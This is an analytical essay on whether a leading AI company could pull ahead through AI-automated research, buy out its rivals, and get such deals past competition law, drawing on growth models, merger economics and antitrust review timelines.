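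The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves as soon as AI takes over the research. Davidson and Houlden use a range from 2 to 32 times the pace of 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. The figure is far below 900 partly because researchers working in parallel get in one another's way and partly because experiments still need chips. Their evidence includes a survey of five AI researchers, whose direct estimates for overall progress ran from 2 to 20 times.

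The returns to research, r, decide whether progress then accelerates or slows down. If research effort so far doubles, software doubles r times. When AI does the research, better software means more research effort, so progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below. The time needed for each doubling of software follows from the time needed for the one before:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

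p measures how much extra researchers help when they all work at once. At the median value of 0.3, doubling their number makes progress about 23 percent faster. Software had been doubling roughly every three months, so an eightfold speed-up cuts the first doubling to about 11 days. At the median r of 1.2, each doubling takes about 3 percent less time than the last. It takes 11 percent less if r is 2.4 and 15 percent more if r is 0.6.

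The value of r is very uncertain. Davidson and Houlden start with an estimate of 1.4 from research on computer vision. They double it to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable models, then raise it to 4 to include improvements made after training. They then lower it to 3 because the supply of chips for experiments would no longer grow, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick the easy discoveries at each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because research will have become harder by 2030. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Each adjustment is larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1, so a moderate error in any of them could turn an acceleration into a slowdown.

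Finally, software cannot improve forever. Davidson and Houlden guess that the distance to its limits equals 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates. They base this on estimates of how much less efficiently AI learns than people do, and how far human learning is from the best possible. They assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches the limit. At the median, r drops below 1 after about a sixth of the distance, so progress accelerates for a while and then slows.

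They find about a 60 percent chance that the explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would fit in more than ten. These are years of overall progress, to which software and computing power have recently contributed about equally. With computing power fixed, an eightfold speed-up in software is therefore only a fourfold speed-up overall. At that speed, a three-month lead would become a gap of about 12 months if the follower also sped up when it reached the same point, compared with 30 months in the tenfold case.

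The simulations also give a 41 percent chance that at least three years of progress happens within some period of four months or less, which is close to the length of a realistic lead. The chance for ten years of progress is 12 percent. Even the largest initial speed-up, 32 times, would give only about five years of overall progress in four months, so the ten-year result requires progress to keep accelerating after AI takes over the research, which depends on r. These odds assume that AI has fully automated AI research and that nobody slows down to understand or check what the AI has made. They also apply to the fastest four months, which might begin after the follower has started its own acceleration.

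Limits on how far software can improve could eventually help the follower. If the leader had 11 years of progress left at the old pace and improved at a constant ten times that pace, it would reach the limit in about 13 months. A follower on the same path would get there three months later and close the gap. To stay ahead, the leader would have to turn its advantage into something more lasting before then.

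### What could hold the leader back

Computing power is a likely constraint because AI companies learn a lot from experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for work other than final training runs. A million AI researchers with no chips to test their ideas on might achieve little. But researchers cited by Davidson and Houlden expected a tenfold cut in their computing power to slow their progress by only 40 percent. Attempts to settle the question from company data have been inconclusive.

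If chips turn out to be the main constraint, the company with the best model may not pull ahead. A follower with more computing power could run more experiments and close the gap. That would favour Google, which makes its own AI chips, over a leader that rents computing power from its rivals.

Some algorithmic improvements also help only at larger scales. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better algorithms add nothing until training also uses more computing power. A leader in that position could make many discoveries during its three months but be unable to benefit from them until its next data centre opened. By then, the follower might have made the same discoveries.

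Training takes time too. If it takes three months to train a new model, a leader with a three-month lead can train only one before the follower reaches the point where the leader started. Eth and Davidson expect better software to shorten training. Davidson and Houlden's results hardly change when their simulations put some of the software gains into faster training instead of better models.

AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose training a model requires two computations that use equal amounts of compute, and AI discovers a way to do one of them with almost none. Training becomes only twice as efficient, because the other computation still uses as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting burst of progress a growth spurt. The leader would jump ahead, then slow down until AI could improve the remaining part, and the follower could catch up in the meantime.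 They also think AI could become much better at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as optimising code, without improving as much at others. A company might then be years ahead in some fields and barely ahead in the rest.

*Lossy self-improvement*, an essay from the newsletter Interconnects, is more sceptical. It argues that AI will become central to its own development, but that friction will grow too, because adding agents and computing power also adds waste and repetition. Its author expects that, in hindsight, progress will look closer to linear than exponential. If so, the gap in capability between the leader and its rivals would grow little, if at all.

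### Is AI speeding up research now?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether the loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They multiply three quantities, and the loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. The first is the return to research, which they put at 1 because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled every year. The second is how much extra research a company gets from one more point on the ECI. The third is how much better algorithms raise the index, for which they use 6.5. The condition is therefore

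1 × extra research per ECI point × 6.5 > 1

For the loop to be strong enough, one more ECI point has to increase research by at least 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual increase by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, AI gave engineers no clear benefit. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that it made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9 percent per point. They conclude that the loop is probably not yet strong enough, though it is getting stronger.

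This conclusion is sensitive to its inputs. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last eight points, the recent rate would be about 19 percent a point, which is above the threshold. One estimate they list has the efficiency of algorithms rising tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7 percent if the other figures stayed the same. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and research depends on chips and data as well as engineers' productivity.

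Two members of the team, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the calibration is very loose. They found none of the evidence for bottlenecks overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on the present pace. In its model, the critical point comes when each improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation of AI. AI development can reach that point before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can also be rapid for other reasons without reaching it. In the model, several organisations that share their improvements can reach the point together even if none could alone. A leader that cut itself off from the others might therefore slow its own progress.

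Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is a more direct attempt to measure how much of the work AI does. Its scale runs from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reported that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude either collaborated closely with people or led on more than 90 percent of the work, but none of the work reached AL5.

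Anthropic built the index by sampling about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorting them into hundreds of categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. A model's ratings of how much its own company relies on it may be inaccurate. Even if they are right, the share of tasks that AI leads does not measure how fast research is moving.

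Suppose the 26 percent referred to working time, AI did that part instantly and nothing else changed. The job would still take 74 percent as long, so research would be only 1.35 times as fast. If AI also halved the time needed for everything else, research would be 2.7 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require all the remaining work, including any waiting for people, to fit into a tenth of the original time. Anthropic has already run into this problem because Claude writes so much code that, according to The Next Web, people's time to review it has become the company's main constraint.

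Other measures suggest that much of the gain in writing code does not carry over to building better models. By Anthropic's own count, the code each of its engineers added to its products per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The engineers reported becoming four times as productive, while technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. Yet the best models' ECI scores have risen at a fairly steady rate since September 2024, and Anthropic has not found a sustained doubling in its own pace of progress. Claude Mythos Preview appeared to bring more than half a year's normal progress in about two months, but a single good model can do that without any lasting change in pace.

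AI may be contributing to research even if the pace of progress is steady. If discoveries are becoming harder to make, companies need more research effort to maintain that pace, and AI may be supplying it. The surveys are also unreliable. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines a risk report from Anthropic, warns that people find it difficult to judge how much AI speeds them up. It also criticises the company for overlooking the possibility of a large acceleration before AI can do all the research alone.

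The leader's rivals will probably get this acceleration too. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* says that the main American laboratories have all begun to automate large parts of their research, and that each could soon have the equivalent of tens or hundreds of thousands of workers. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary reported that OpenAI was also automating research. A gap like the 57 months in the example above is improbable unless something prevents the rivals from using their own AI.

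### Applying this to today's lead

OpenAI led Anthropic by 1.7 months in September 2026, and the size of the future gap depends mainly on how much progress speeds up. If each company accelerates when it reaches the same point, the gap, measured in months of progress at the old pace, is the lead multiplied by the speed-up. It would be 3.4 months at twice the old pace, about seven months at four times (Davidson and Houlden's median starting point with computing power fixed), and 17 months at ten times. In all three cases Anthropic would still be only 1.7 months behind on the calendar. If both companies accelerated at the same time to ten times the old pace, Anthropic would be about five days behind on the calendar.

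An outsider can check whether the pace has changed. At 14 points a year, the ECI record should rise by seven points in six months. It would rise by 14 if the pace had doubled and by 70 if it were ten times as fast. A single large jump is weak evidence, especially when Epoch has revised its scores, but several successive releases above the old trend would be strong evidence. If the leader stops releasing its best models, this check fails, and an outsider would have to rely on less direct signs, such as a company using far more of its computing power internally while its public models improved no faster than before.

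## How to judge whether the leader could buy its rivals

The main American AI companies are all automating their research, so the leader may be unable to outpace every rival and may try to buy some of them instead. It would need to offer a price that a rival's owners would accept, find a way to pay it, and persuade whoever controls the votes. Some rivals belong to companies richer than any likely buyer, and anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model even if its developer is bought.

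### What the leader could buy

Buying a whole company removes an independent competitor and gives the leader that competitor's models, secrets, staff and computing contracts, but it is slow. Kazimirov (2025) notes in *Mergers & Cooptive Acquisitions* that an ordinary acquisition may involve board approvals, extensive disclosures and bargaining over who bears the legal risks. A leader only a few months ahead may prefer to buy just the part of its rival that it most needs.

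The leader could buy a rival's staff. In an "acquihire", the buyer takes on a start-up's engineers and usually cares little about its products. The engineers get shares in the buyer, and the start-up's investors get cash. In what Kazimirov calls a quasi-merger, the buyer also licenses the start-up's technology but leaves the company in existence, which can let the deal avoid merger review. His examples are Google's deal with Character.AI, Microsoft's with Inflection and Amazon's with Adept. An exclusive licence also stops the start-up from offering its technology to anyone else.

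Removing OpenAI or Anthropic as a rival by hiring away its staff would be much harder. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) predicted that the listing would make thousands of Anthropic's current and former employees paper millionaires. The leader would have to offer very large sums to tempt many of them away, and hiring a dozen would not stop the rest from building the next model.

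Rivals already rent computing capacity to one another. Anthropic has committed at least $110 billion to Amazon, about $114.5 billion to Google and $44.9 billion to Microsoft for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). SpaceXAI also rents chips to Anthropic. SpaceXAI cannot train its own models on those chips, but it can spend the rent on new ones. Renting a rival's chips therefore holds the rival back only until it can replace them, which might be long enough for a leader that needs only a few more months.

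| What the leader buys | What competition loses | What can still compete |
|---|---|---|
| The whole company | An independent developer and its future models | Staff who leave to start again, and copies of any open-weight models |
| Computing capacity | The research the rival would have done with those chips | The rival, with fewer chips and more cash |
| Key staff | Much of the rival's ability to build its next model | Its existing models and the staff who stay |
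| An exclusive licence | Everyone else's access to the rival's technology | The rival's staff, if they can build something new |
| A non-exclusive licence | Little at first | The rival and its other customers |
| A minority stake | Perhaps some of the rival's independence | The rival, under its existing managers |

The leader may not make good use of what it buys. In *Coopting Disruption*, Lemley and Wansley argue that engineers from a start-up become less inventive inside a large company, where cautious managers can veto their projects and their pay no longer depends on their own product. They also cite research that found 5 to 7 percent of drug companies' purchases of biotech start-ups were "killer acquisitions", in which the buyer shut down the start-up's work. A leader could accept such waste if it only wanted to be alone at the frontier, but not if it hoped to speed up its own research.

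### Why the leader can outbid other buyers

A monopoly usually earns more than two competing companies earn together, because competition pushes prices down. In 1982 the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery used this to explain why a monopolist might patent new inventions before a challenger could. The same reasoning applies to buying a competitor.

Suppose the leader would earn 100 as a monopoly, but it and its only rival earn 30 each when they compete. Buying the rival would raise the leader's profit by 70, while the rival's owners would give up only 30 by selling. Any price between 30 and 70 would leave both sides better off and their customers worse off.

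Other bidders would find it hard to outbid the leader. *Potential Competition and Antitrust Analysis* (Salop, 2021) imagines a dominant company and a smaller one bidding for the same start-up. The dominant company earns 200 and would keep earning it if it won, but would earn only 100 if the smaller company won, so it could pay up to 100 for the start-up. Winning would raise the smaller company's profit from 20 to 60, so it would pay at most 40. The dominant company can win with a bid of 41 and still be 59 better off than if it had lost.

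In 2012, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, asked colleagues how much to pay for young companies such as Instagram that might become "very disruptive to us". He wrote the next day that he had not meant to suggest buying them to prevent competition. But on the day Facebook bought Instagram, Lemley and Wansley report, he agreed with a colleague who had called it a threat, and added, "The thing about startups though is you can often acquire them."

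An AI company's advantage in bidding for a rival depends on how much a monopoly would be worth, and open-weight models would limit what a monopoly could charge. If removing the rival raised the leader's earnings from 30 to only 60, the purchase would be worth 30 to the leader. The rival is already worth 30 to its owners, so a deal would produce no gain to share. Salop notes that two companies can together earn more than a monopoly would if the newcomer has much lower costs or a very different product. The leader also gains less from buying one rival when several remain, because it pays the full price while the others share the benefit of weaker competition.

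In *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1984), Reinganum challenged Gilbert and Newbery's view that monopolies tend to last. In her model, nobody knows when research will succeed, and the established company invests less in it than a challenger does. A monopoly may invest less partly because a new product would replace some of its existing sales. This matters less in AI, where customers soon leave old models anyway. Reinganum's result also concerns who invents the next product, so a company that had fallen behind in research could still outbid other buyers for the challenger.

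### Why the last rival costs the most

A leader with several rivals has to deal with holdout, where an owner refuses to sell because their company will be worth more once the leader has bought the others. *Mergers by Partial Acquisition* (Lindqvist, 2004) analyses this problem with three equal companies.

Suppose three companies each earn 30. If only two were left, each would earn 45, and a monopoly would earn 100. If the leader buys one rival for 30, its current earnings, the other can earn 45 by staying independent and will not sell for less. Buying both would therefore cost 75 and leave the leader with 25, less than the 30 it started with. So the leader buys neither, even though a monopoly would earn more than the three companies combined.

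The problem is worse if the leader bids for both rivals at once. Each rival can hope that the other sells, so each demands 45, leaving the leader with only 10. But holdout matters less when a monopoly is worth much more. If the leader buys the rivals one after the other, the purchases pay off if the monopoly earns more than 105. A company that expects AI to give it an overwhelming advantage could afford to pay the last rival a high price, while one that expects ordinary market dominance might not.

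Lindqvist's solution is for the leader to buy a stake in its last target before bidding for the other rival. This leaves it with fewer shares to buy at the higher price. In the example, finishing the buyouts is worthwhile only if the stake is larger than one third. With exactly one third, the leader would pay 30 for the other company and 30 for the remaining two thirds of its last target, keeping 40 of the monopoly's 100. It would also earn 40 if it stopped after buying the stake, with 30 from its own business and 10 from its third of the rival.

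Lindqvist considers such stakes a possible sign that an anticompetitive merger is coming. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the buyers of $26 billion in shares that Anthropic sold privately alongside its listing, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). But all three also supply Anthropic, so they have good reasons to invest without planning a takeover.

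Amazon has invested in both of the main independent companies. It has put at least $13 billion into Anthropic and agreed in early 2026 to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round* reported that $35 billion of this depended on OpenAI going public or reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI). If either company bought the other, Amazon would own shares in both the buyer and the target, so it might care less about the price than about whether the merged company would earn more. But Amazon also sells cloud computing to both, and a single large customer might bargain harder than two separate ones.

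Buying every rival is more practical when there are few of them. *The Limits of Monopolization Through Acquisition* (Kamien and Zang, 1990) finds that, under simplifying assumptions, companies can monopolise an industry this way only if it has relatively few firms. The AI frontier has few enough companies for a monopoly to be conceivable. There are five main American ones, so the leader would have to buy or outpace the other four, as well as any Chinese company that caught up.

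High buyout prices can also attract new rivals. Rasmusen (1988), in *Entry for Buyout*, shows that a company may enter an otherwise unprofitable market because it expects the established firm to buy it. The newcomer can threaten to keep prices low until it gets an offer. Rasmusen adds that the presence of several established firms or several potential entrants can discourage this. Denicolò and Polo (2024), in *Acquisitions, innovation and the entrenchment of monopoly*, find that the hope of a buyout encourages invention at first, but repeated purchases may later reduce it by strengthening the monopoly.

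OpenAI would have gained no lasting protection by buying every rival in 2020, because some of its own staff left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Researchers who left a leader today would need far more computing power to catch up. Salop points out that a dominant company can outbid a young competitor for supplies the competitor needs. An AI leader could use contracts for scarce chips in this way to delay new entrants by several months without buying any of them.

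All these examples assume that a rival can keep earning its share if it refuses to sell. That is less likely if the leader is pulling away. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) models an industry in which the value of a company's AI model depends on how it compares with the competition, so progress by one company makes its rivals' models less valuable. If the last rival expected its profit to fall from 45 to 10, it might accept a little more than 10. A rival that the leader would soon outpace is therefore less able to hold out for a high price than one that can keep up.

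### Could the leader afford it?

A leader's revenue would not be enough to buy a large rival. Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year at the end of October 2026, $10 billion more than a month earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*. The Paypers put OpenAI's at $50 billion that month, though Axios had reported nearly $70 billion in late September. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. That is about nine times Anthropic's annualized revenue, and two of the four companies run their own frontier laboratories.

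Revenue also has to cover the leader's costs. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 but made an operating loss of $693 million. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) gives an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion. Anthropic's listing and private sale of shares together raised about $107 billion, which would cover less than a tenth of OpenAI's valuation.

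The leader would therefore have to pay mostly in its own shares. It would issue new ones to the rival's owners, who would become part-owners of the merged company. The more valuable the leader's shares are compared with the rival's, the fewer it has to issue. If L is the leader's value and R is the rival's, and the leader offers 30 percent more than the rival is worth, the leader's existing owners keep

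L / (L + 1.3R)

Suppose the leader is worth $1.4 trillion, the valuation OpenAI sought in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026). Suppose also that its rival is worth $900 billion, a hypothetical figure. With the 30 percent premium, the rival costs $1.17 trillion, and the leader's owners keep 1.4 ÷ (1.4 + 1.17), or about 54 percent, of the merged company.

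Now suppose the leader pulls far ahead, so that its value rises to $7 trillion and the rival's halves to $450 billion. The rival now costs $585 billion, and the leader's owners keep about 92 percent of the combined company. By waiting, they give up about 8 percent instead of 46 percent.

But the rival's value might not fall, because investors who saw one company make a huge advance might decide that all AI companies were worth more. If the rival's value doubled to $1.8 trillion while the leader's rose to $7 trillion, the leader's owners would keep only 75 percent of the combined company. If the leader bought four such companies, its owners would lose control unless they had special voting rights.

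| Leader's value | Each rival's value before the premium | Share kept after buying one rival | Share kept after buying four equal rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion | $900 billion | 54% | 23% |
| $7 trillion | $450 billion | 92% | 75% |
| $7 trillion | $1.8 trillion | 75% | 43% |

Even with a large share of the merged company, the leader's owners lose money on the deal unless the two companies are worth more together than apart by at least the premium. The premium is $270 billion in the first example, but only $135 billion after the leader pulls ahead.

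The real companies were much closer in value than those in the examples. By 6 November, OpenAI had raised about $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion in March, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). It had wanted a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Anthropic closed its first day of trading on 19 November worth about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion including staff options and similar claims. The higher figure is more relevant here because a buyer would have to allow for those claims too.

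If OpenAI had bought Anthropic at those values with a 30 percent premium, OpenAI's shareholders would have kept about 35 percent of the merged company. If Anthropic had bought OpenAI on the same terms, Anthropic's shareholders would have kept about 53 percent. Either deal would be closer to a merger of equals than to a leader absorbing a weaker rival. Anthropic's founders might still keep control through their special share.

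Market prices can also change faster than companies can agree on a deal. The Paypers reported that prospective investors valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October 2026. By early November, after technology shares fell, the valuation under discussion had dropped to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion. If Anthropic had bought the hypothetical $900 billion rival, its owners would have kept 63 percent of the combined company at the October value but only 51 percent at $1.2 trillion. The drop took about a month, and OpenAI's lead in September was less than two months.

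A leader that hides its best model also hides the strongest evidence that it has pulled ahead, and its shares will not be worth $7 trillion in total unless investors believe that it has. It could show the model privately to the rival's board, but the rival would then know what was possible and might spend more on catching up or demand a larger share of the merged company.

### Which rivals would sell?

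OpenAI and Anthropic are the most plausible targets because a buyer could acquire either without also taking on a much larger group. A high price alone might not be enough to buy Anthropic. Its seven founders own about 10 percent of its shares, worth nearly $150 billion at the listing price, so a 30 percent premium would bring them about $45 billion more. They could still refuse, because they control half the vote on important matters. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance its investors' profits against its public mission. It has said that reducing the risks from AI requires control and capital to be in fewer hands. Its founders might use that argument to justify buying a rival or selling to one they trusted.

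OpenAI is private, so a buyer cannot buy up its shares on the stock market. Its need for money could make it more willing to negotiate a sale. It cut the target for its latest funding round from at least $30 billion to between $15 billion and $20 billion as investors worried about the cost of AI infrastructure. But investors were still offering billions at a valuation nearly 50% higher than in March, so OpenAI was not desperate to sell.

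A buyer for Google DeepMind, Meta's laboratory or SpaceXAI would have to buy the parent company or persuade it to sell. Alphabet and Meta use their AI in their own products and can fund research from advertising, so neither has an obvious reason to sell to a competitor. SpaceXAI was easier to buy before it merged with SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026. An independent laboratory can therefore merge with a larger company and stop being a realistic target before the leader can afford it.

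Chinese companies may be cheaper to buy. Nairametrics reported in October that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was close to raising $12 billion, about as much as OpenAI received in the first instalment of its latest round. But if the leading company were American, it would need the Chinese government's permission to take over one of the country's main AI companies, and it could not count on getting that at any price. A leading Chinese company trying to buy an American rival would face the same problem with the US government.

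Buying the developer of an open-weight model would stop only its future releases. The models already released would remain available, but they would gradually fall behind unless someone improved them. If the best of them is eight points behind on the Epoch index and the frontier gains 14 points a year, the gap would be 22 points a year later. But the leader would have to buy or outpace every company able to release a better open model.

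A leader that cannot buy Google DeepMind has to outpace it. Buying OpenAI or Anthropic could help by adding computing power and researchers, but the leader would lose part of its lead while combining two large organisations.

### What has happened in real deals

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reportedly approached Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about replacing Altman and merging the two companies. Reuters reported that Amodei declined. Altman returned within days. The opportunity arose from a crisis at OpenAI, not from a lead that made one company easy to buy. By November 2026, Anthropic was worth more than OpenAI.

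The two large purchases of 2026 were of companies that other AI developers rely on. In September, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and other AI tools, for $12.93 billion. The Next Web reported that Nvidia promised to leave Hugging Face open. Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker, and the purchase did not remove a frontier laboratory. But as the owner, Nvidia could make work harder for the many open-model developers who use the site. Salop warns that a dominant company may buy a business like this to stop it from helping competitors.

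SpaceX bought Cursor, which makes a tool for writing software with AI models, including those of SpaceXAI's rivals. In August, OpenAI announced that it intended to cut off Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date. The purchase gave SpaceX a product that could bring customers to its own models, but losing OpenAI's models could make that product less useful. A leader that bought a rival could likewise lose suppliers and customers that did not want to depend on a competitor.

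Buying early is usually cheaper. Google acquired DeepMind in 2014, when the laboratory's value lay mainly in what it might invent. OpenAI and Anthropic can no longer be bought that cheaply. A leader could still buy small laboratories before they became serious rivals, but it would have to guess which ones would. If it paid well for all of them, more researchers would have a reason to start one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a corporation that would buy its competitors. Its costs could also rise if new companies entered the market or owners held out for a higher price.

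### Could a rival agree to stop?

A rival could also stop competing without selling itself. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project that came close to building AGI first, if that project was safety-conscious and shared OpenAI's values. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI said it would settle the details case by case, but that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

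If OpenAI kept this promise, the leader could get its help without paying a trillion dollars. The two companies would still have to agree on what OpenAI would contribute, such as computing power, staff or algorithmic secrets, and what its investors would get in return. The clause also lets OpenAI decide that the leader is too careless to deserve help, or that success is more than two years away.

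Small leads make the clause even harder to apply. If one company had a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, a company two months behind it would probably have nearly the same chance. OpenAI could then argue that the other project would not build AGI first.

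## How to judge whether competition law would stop it

OpenAI's promise to stop competing raises legal as well as practical problems. If OpenAI negotiated terms for dropping its own research and helping the leader, two competitors would be agreeing not to compete, and American law restricts such agreements as well as mergers. Section 7 of the Clayton Act covers purchases. Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers agreements between companies, and section 2 covers what a company does alone to gain or keep a monopoly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Justice Department share most of the enforcement, but states and private parties can also sue.

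### Buying a rival

Section 7 forbids a purchase of shares or assets if its effect "may be substantially to lessen competition", so the government does not have to wait for prices to rise. It usually begins with market shares. In their 2023 guidelines, the two agencies use an index that adds up the squares of every company's percentage share. They presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800.

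Suppose five frontier companies each have 20 percent of the market. The index is 5 × 20², or 2,000. If two of them merge, it rises to 40² + 3 × 20², or 2,800, far beyond both limits. But if the market also includes five developers of open-weight models, and all ten companies have 10 percent each, the same merger raises the index only from 1,000 to 1,200, and the presumption does not apply. Much of the case would therefore depend on whether models that are four to eight months behind compete with the best ones.

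The leader might have a stronger legal case for buying a rival if it waited. In 1974 the Supreme Court allowed a merger of coal producers, in *United States v. General Dynamics*, because the company being bought had little uncommitted coal left and its past sales overstated its future strength. A leader could make a similar argument about a rival whose models had become obsolete, though by then it would have less need to buy that rival.

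### How long a review takes

Companies must notify the agencies before completing most deals worth more than $133.9 million, the 2026 threshold in Koley Jessen's *2026 Increases to HSR Act Filing Thresholds*. Any purchase of a frontier company would far exceed that amount. Mondaq's *DOJ Reinstates Targeted Second Requests* describes the review process. The companies wait 30 days while the agencies take a first look, and the buyer may withdraw and refile once to restart the clock. An agency that still has concerns issues a "second request", a compulsory demand that can cover millions of documents. The companies often need up to six months to comply and cannot complete the deal during that time. The agency then has another 30 days to decide whether to sue, or 60 if the companies have signed the Justice Department's standard timing agreement.

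In the first half of 2026, full investigations that ended with a published outcome took 9.9 months on average, according to Akin's *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026). Those that ended without a public statement took about eight months. *DAMITT 2025 Review*, a separate count by the law firm Dechert, found a median of 11.6 months for 2025. If the agency sues, a trial adds more time.

The Justice Department introduced a faster route for merger reviews in July 2026. According to Mondaq's *A Faster Track To Merger Clearance*, the companies first hand over a limited set of important documents. They can then meet the Antitrust Division's leaders within 21 days and get a decision within another 14. If gathering the documents took a month, the whole review could take a little over three months. But the decision may be to open a full investigation, which is likely when two of the best AI companies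 want to merge. The FTC does not offer this route, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Revitalizes Expedited Review Process For Second Requests*.

The European Commission reviews large mergers wherever the companies are based, if they sell enough in the EU. Its in-depth investigations averaged 15.5 months in 2025, according to Dechert's *DAMITT Q1 2026* (2026). The figure for early 2026 was 14.1 months, but it comes from a single case. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has 40 working days for a first review and another 24 weeks, which it can extend, for an in-depth one.

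| Review | Length | Multiple of OpenAI's 1.7-month lead in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First US waiting period | 30 days | 0.6 |
| The same, with one refiling | 60 days | 1.2 |
| Justice Department's fast route, with a month to gather documents | About 3 months | 1.8 |
| Average full US investigation with a published outcome, first half of 2026 | 9.9 months | 5.8 |
| Average in-depth EU investigation, 2025 | 15.5 months | 9.1 |

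The companies must keep competing as separate businesses during the review. A rival 1.7 months behind would reach the leader's starting point early in a 9.9-month investigation and keep improving for the other 8.2 months. At the usual 14 points a year on the Epoch index, its models would end up almost ten points better than the leader's were when the review began. The leader would have improved too, but it would still face a strong competitor if the authorities blocked the deal.

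Even a failed purchase might help the leader. Merger agreements commonly stop the target from taking on large new commitments without the buyer's consent. An AI company that could not freely order chips for ten months might fall behind. Its board would therefore have good reason to insist on keeping the right to order them, and on a large payment if the deal collapsed.

The leader could also be tempted to complete the deal early. The fine for this is a little over $50,000 a day, so ten months would cost about $16 million, which is trivial in a trillion-dollar merger. The main deterrent is a court's power to order the companies to stay separate.

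The agencies have not been especially hostile to mergers. In the first half of 2026 they settled seven merger cases and filed no new challenges, according to Dechert's *DAMITT Q2 2026* (2026). A typical settlement makes the companies sell a business or accept rules on their conduct, and it is hard to see what OpenAI or Anthropic could sell that would preserve competition at the frontier. States can also challenge a merger that the federal agencies allow. After the Justice Department declined to challenge Paramount Skydance's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, 12 states challenged it, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). They settled in September 2026 without requiring the company to sell anything.

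### Hiring the team and licensing the technology

A leading AI company with little time may prefer the kind of quasi-merger Kazimirov describes. Because the buyer acquires no voting shares, it often does not have to notify competition authorities in advance.

In March 2024, Microsoft hired almost all the employees of Inflection, a maker of AI models and chatbots, including its chief executive. It also took a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology. The European Commission looked into the deal but dropped the case because of limits on its jurisdiction, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026). The CMA decided that hiring a team could count as a merger, then cleared the deal in September, almost six months after the announcement. If it had objected, it would have had to separate Microsoft from people who had been working there since the spring.

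The CMA cleared the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor. That reason would not apply if a leader tried the same thing with OpenAI or Anthropic. American authorities can challenge a purchase of assets under section 7 even if the buyer did not have to report it. Mayer Brown reports that they had taken no action against such deals by late November 2026, although FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in January that his agency was examining whether companies were structuring them to avoid notification.

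The European Commission may become stricter. In April 2026 it published a draft of its first new merger guidelines in 20 years, under which it would take a more forward-looking view of markets. The law firm Mayer Brown expects this to allow closer scrutiny of deals in which a company removes a young competitor by hiring its staff. The Commission would still need jurisdiction to review such a deal.

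Ordinary recruitment is much harder to stop. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. If the leading company hired a rival's researchers one at a time, without licensing anything, merger law probably would not cover it.

### Winning with a better product

A company does not need permission to outpace its rivals. Section 2 of the Sherman Act makes it illegal to monopolise a market, but the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Grinnell* (1966) that having a monopoly is not enough to break this law. The company must also have gained or kept the monopoly by improper means, rather than through a superior product, business skill or luck. A company that became the only one at the frontier because its AI did better research would be within the law, even if it charged high prices.

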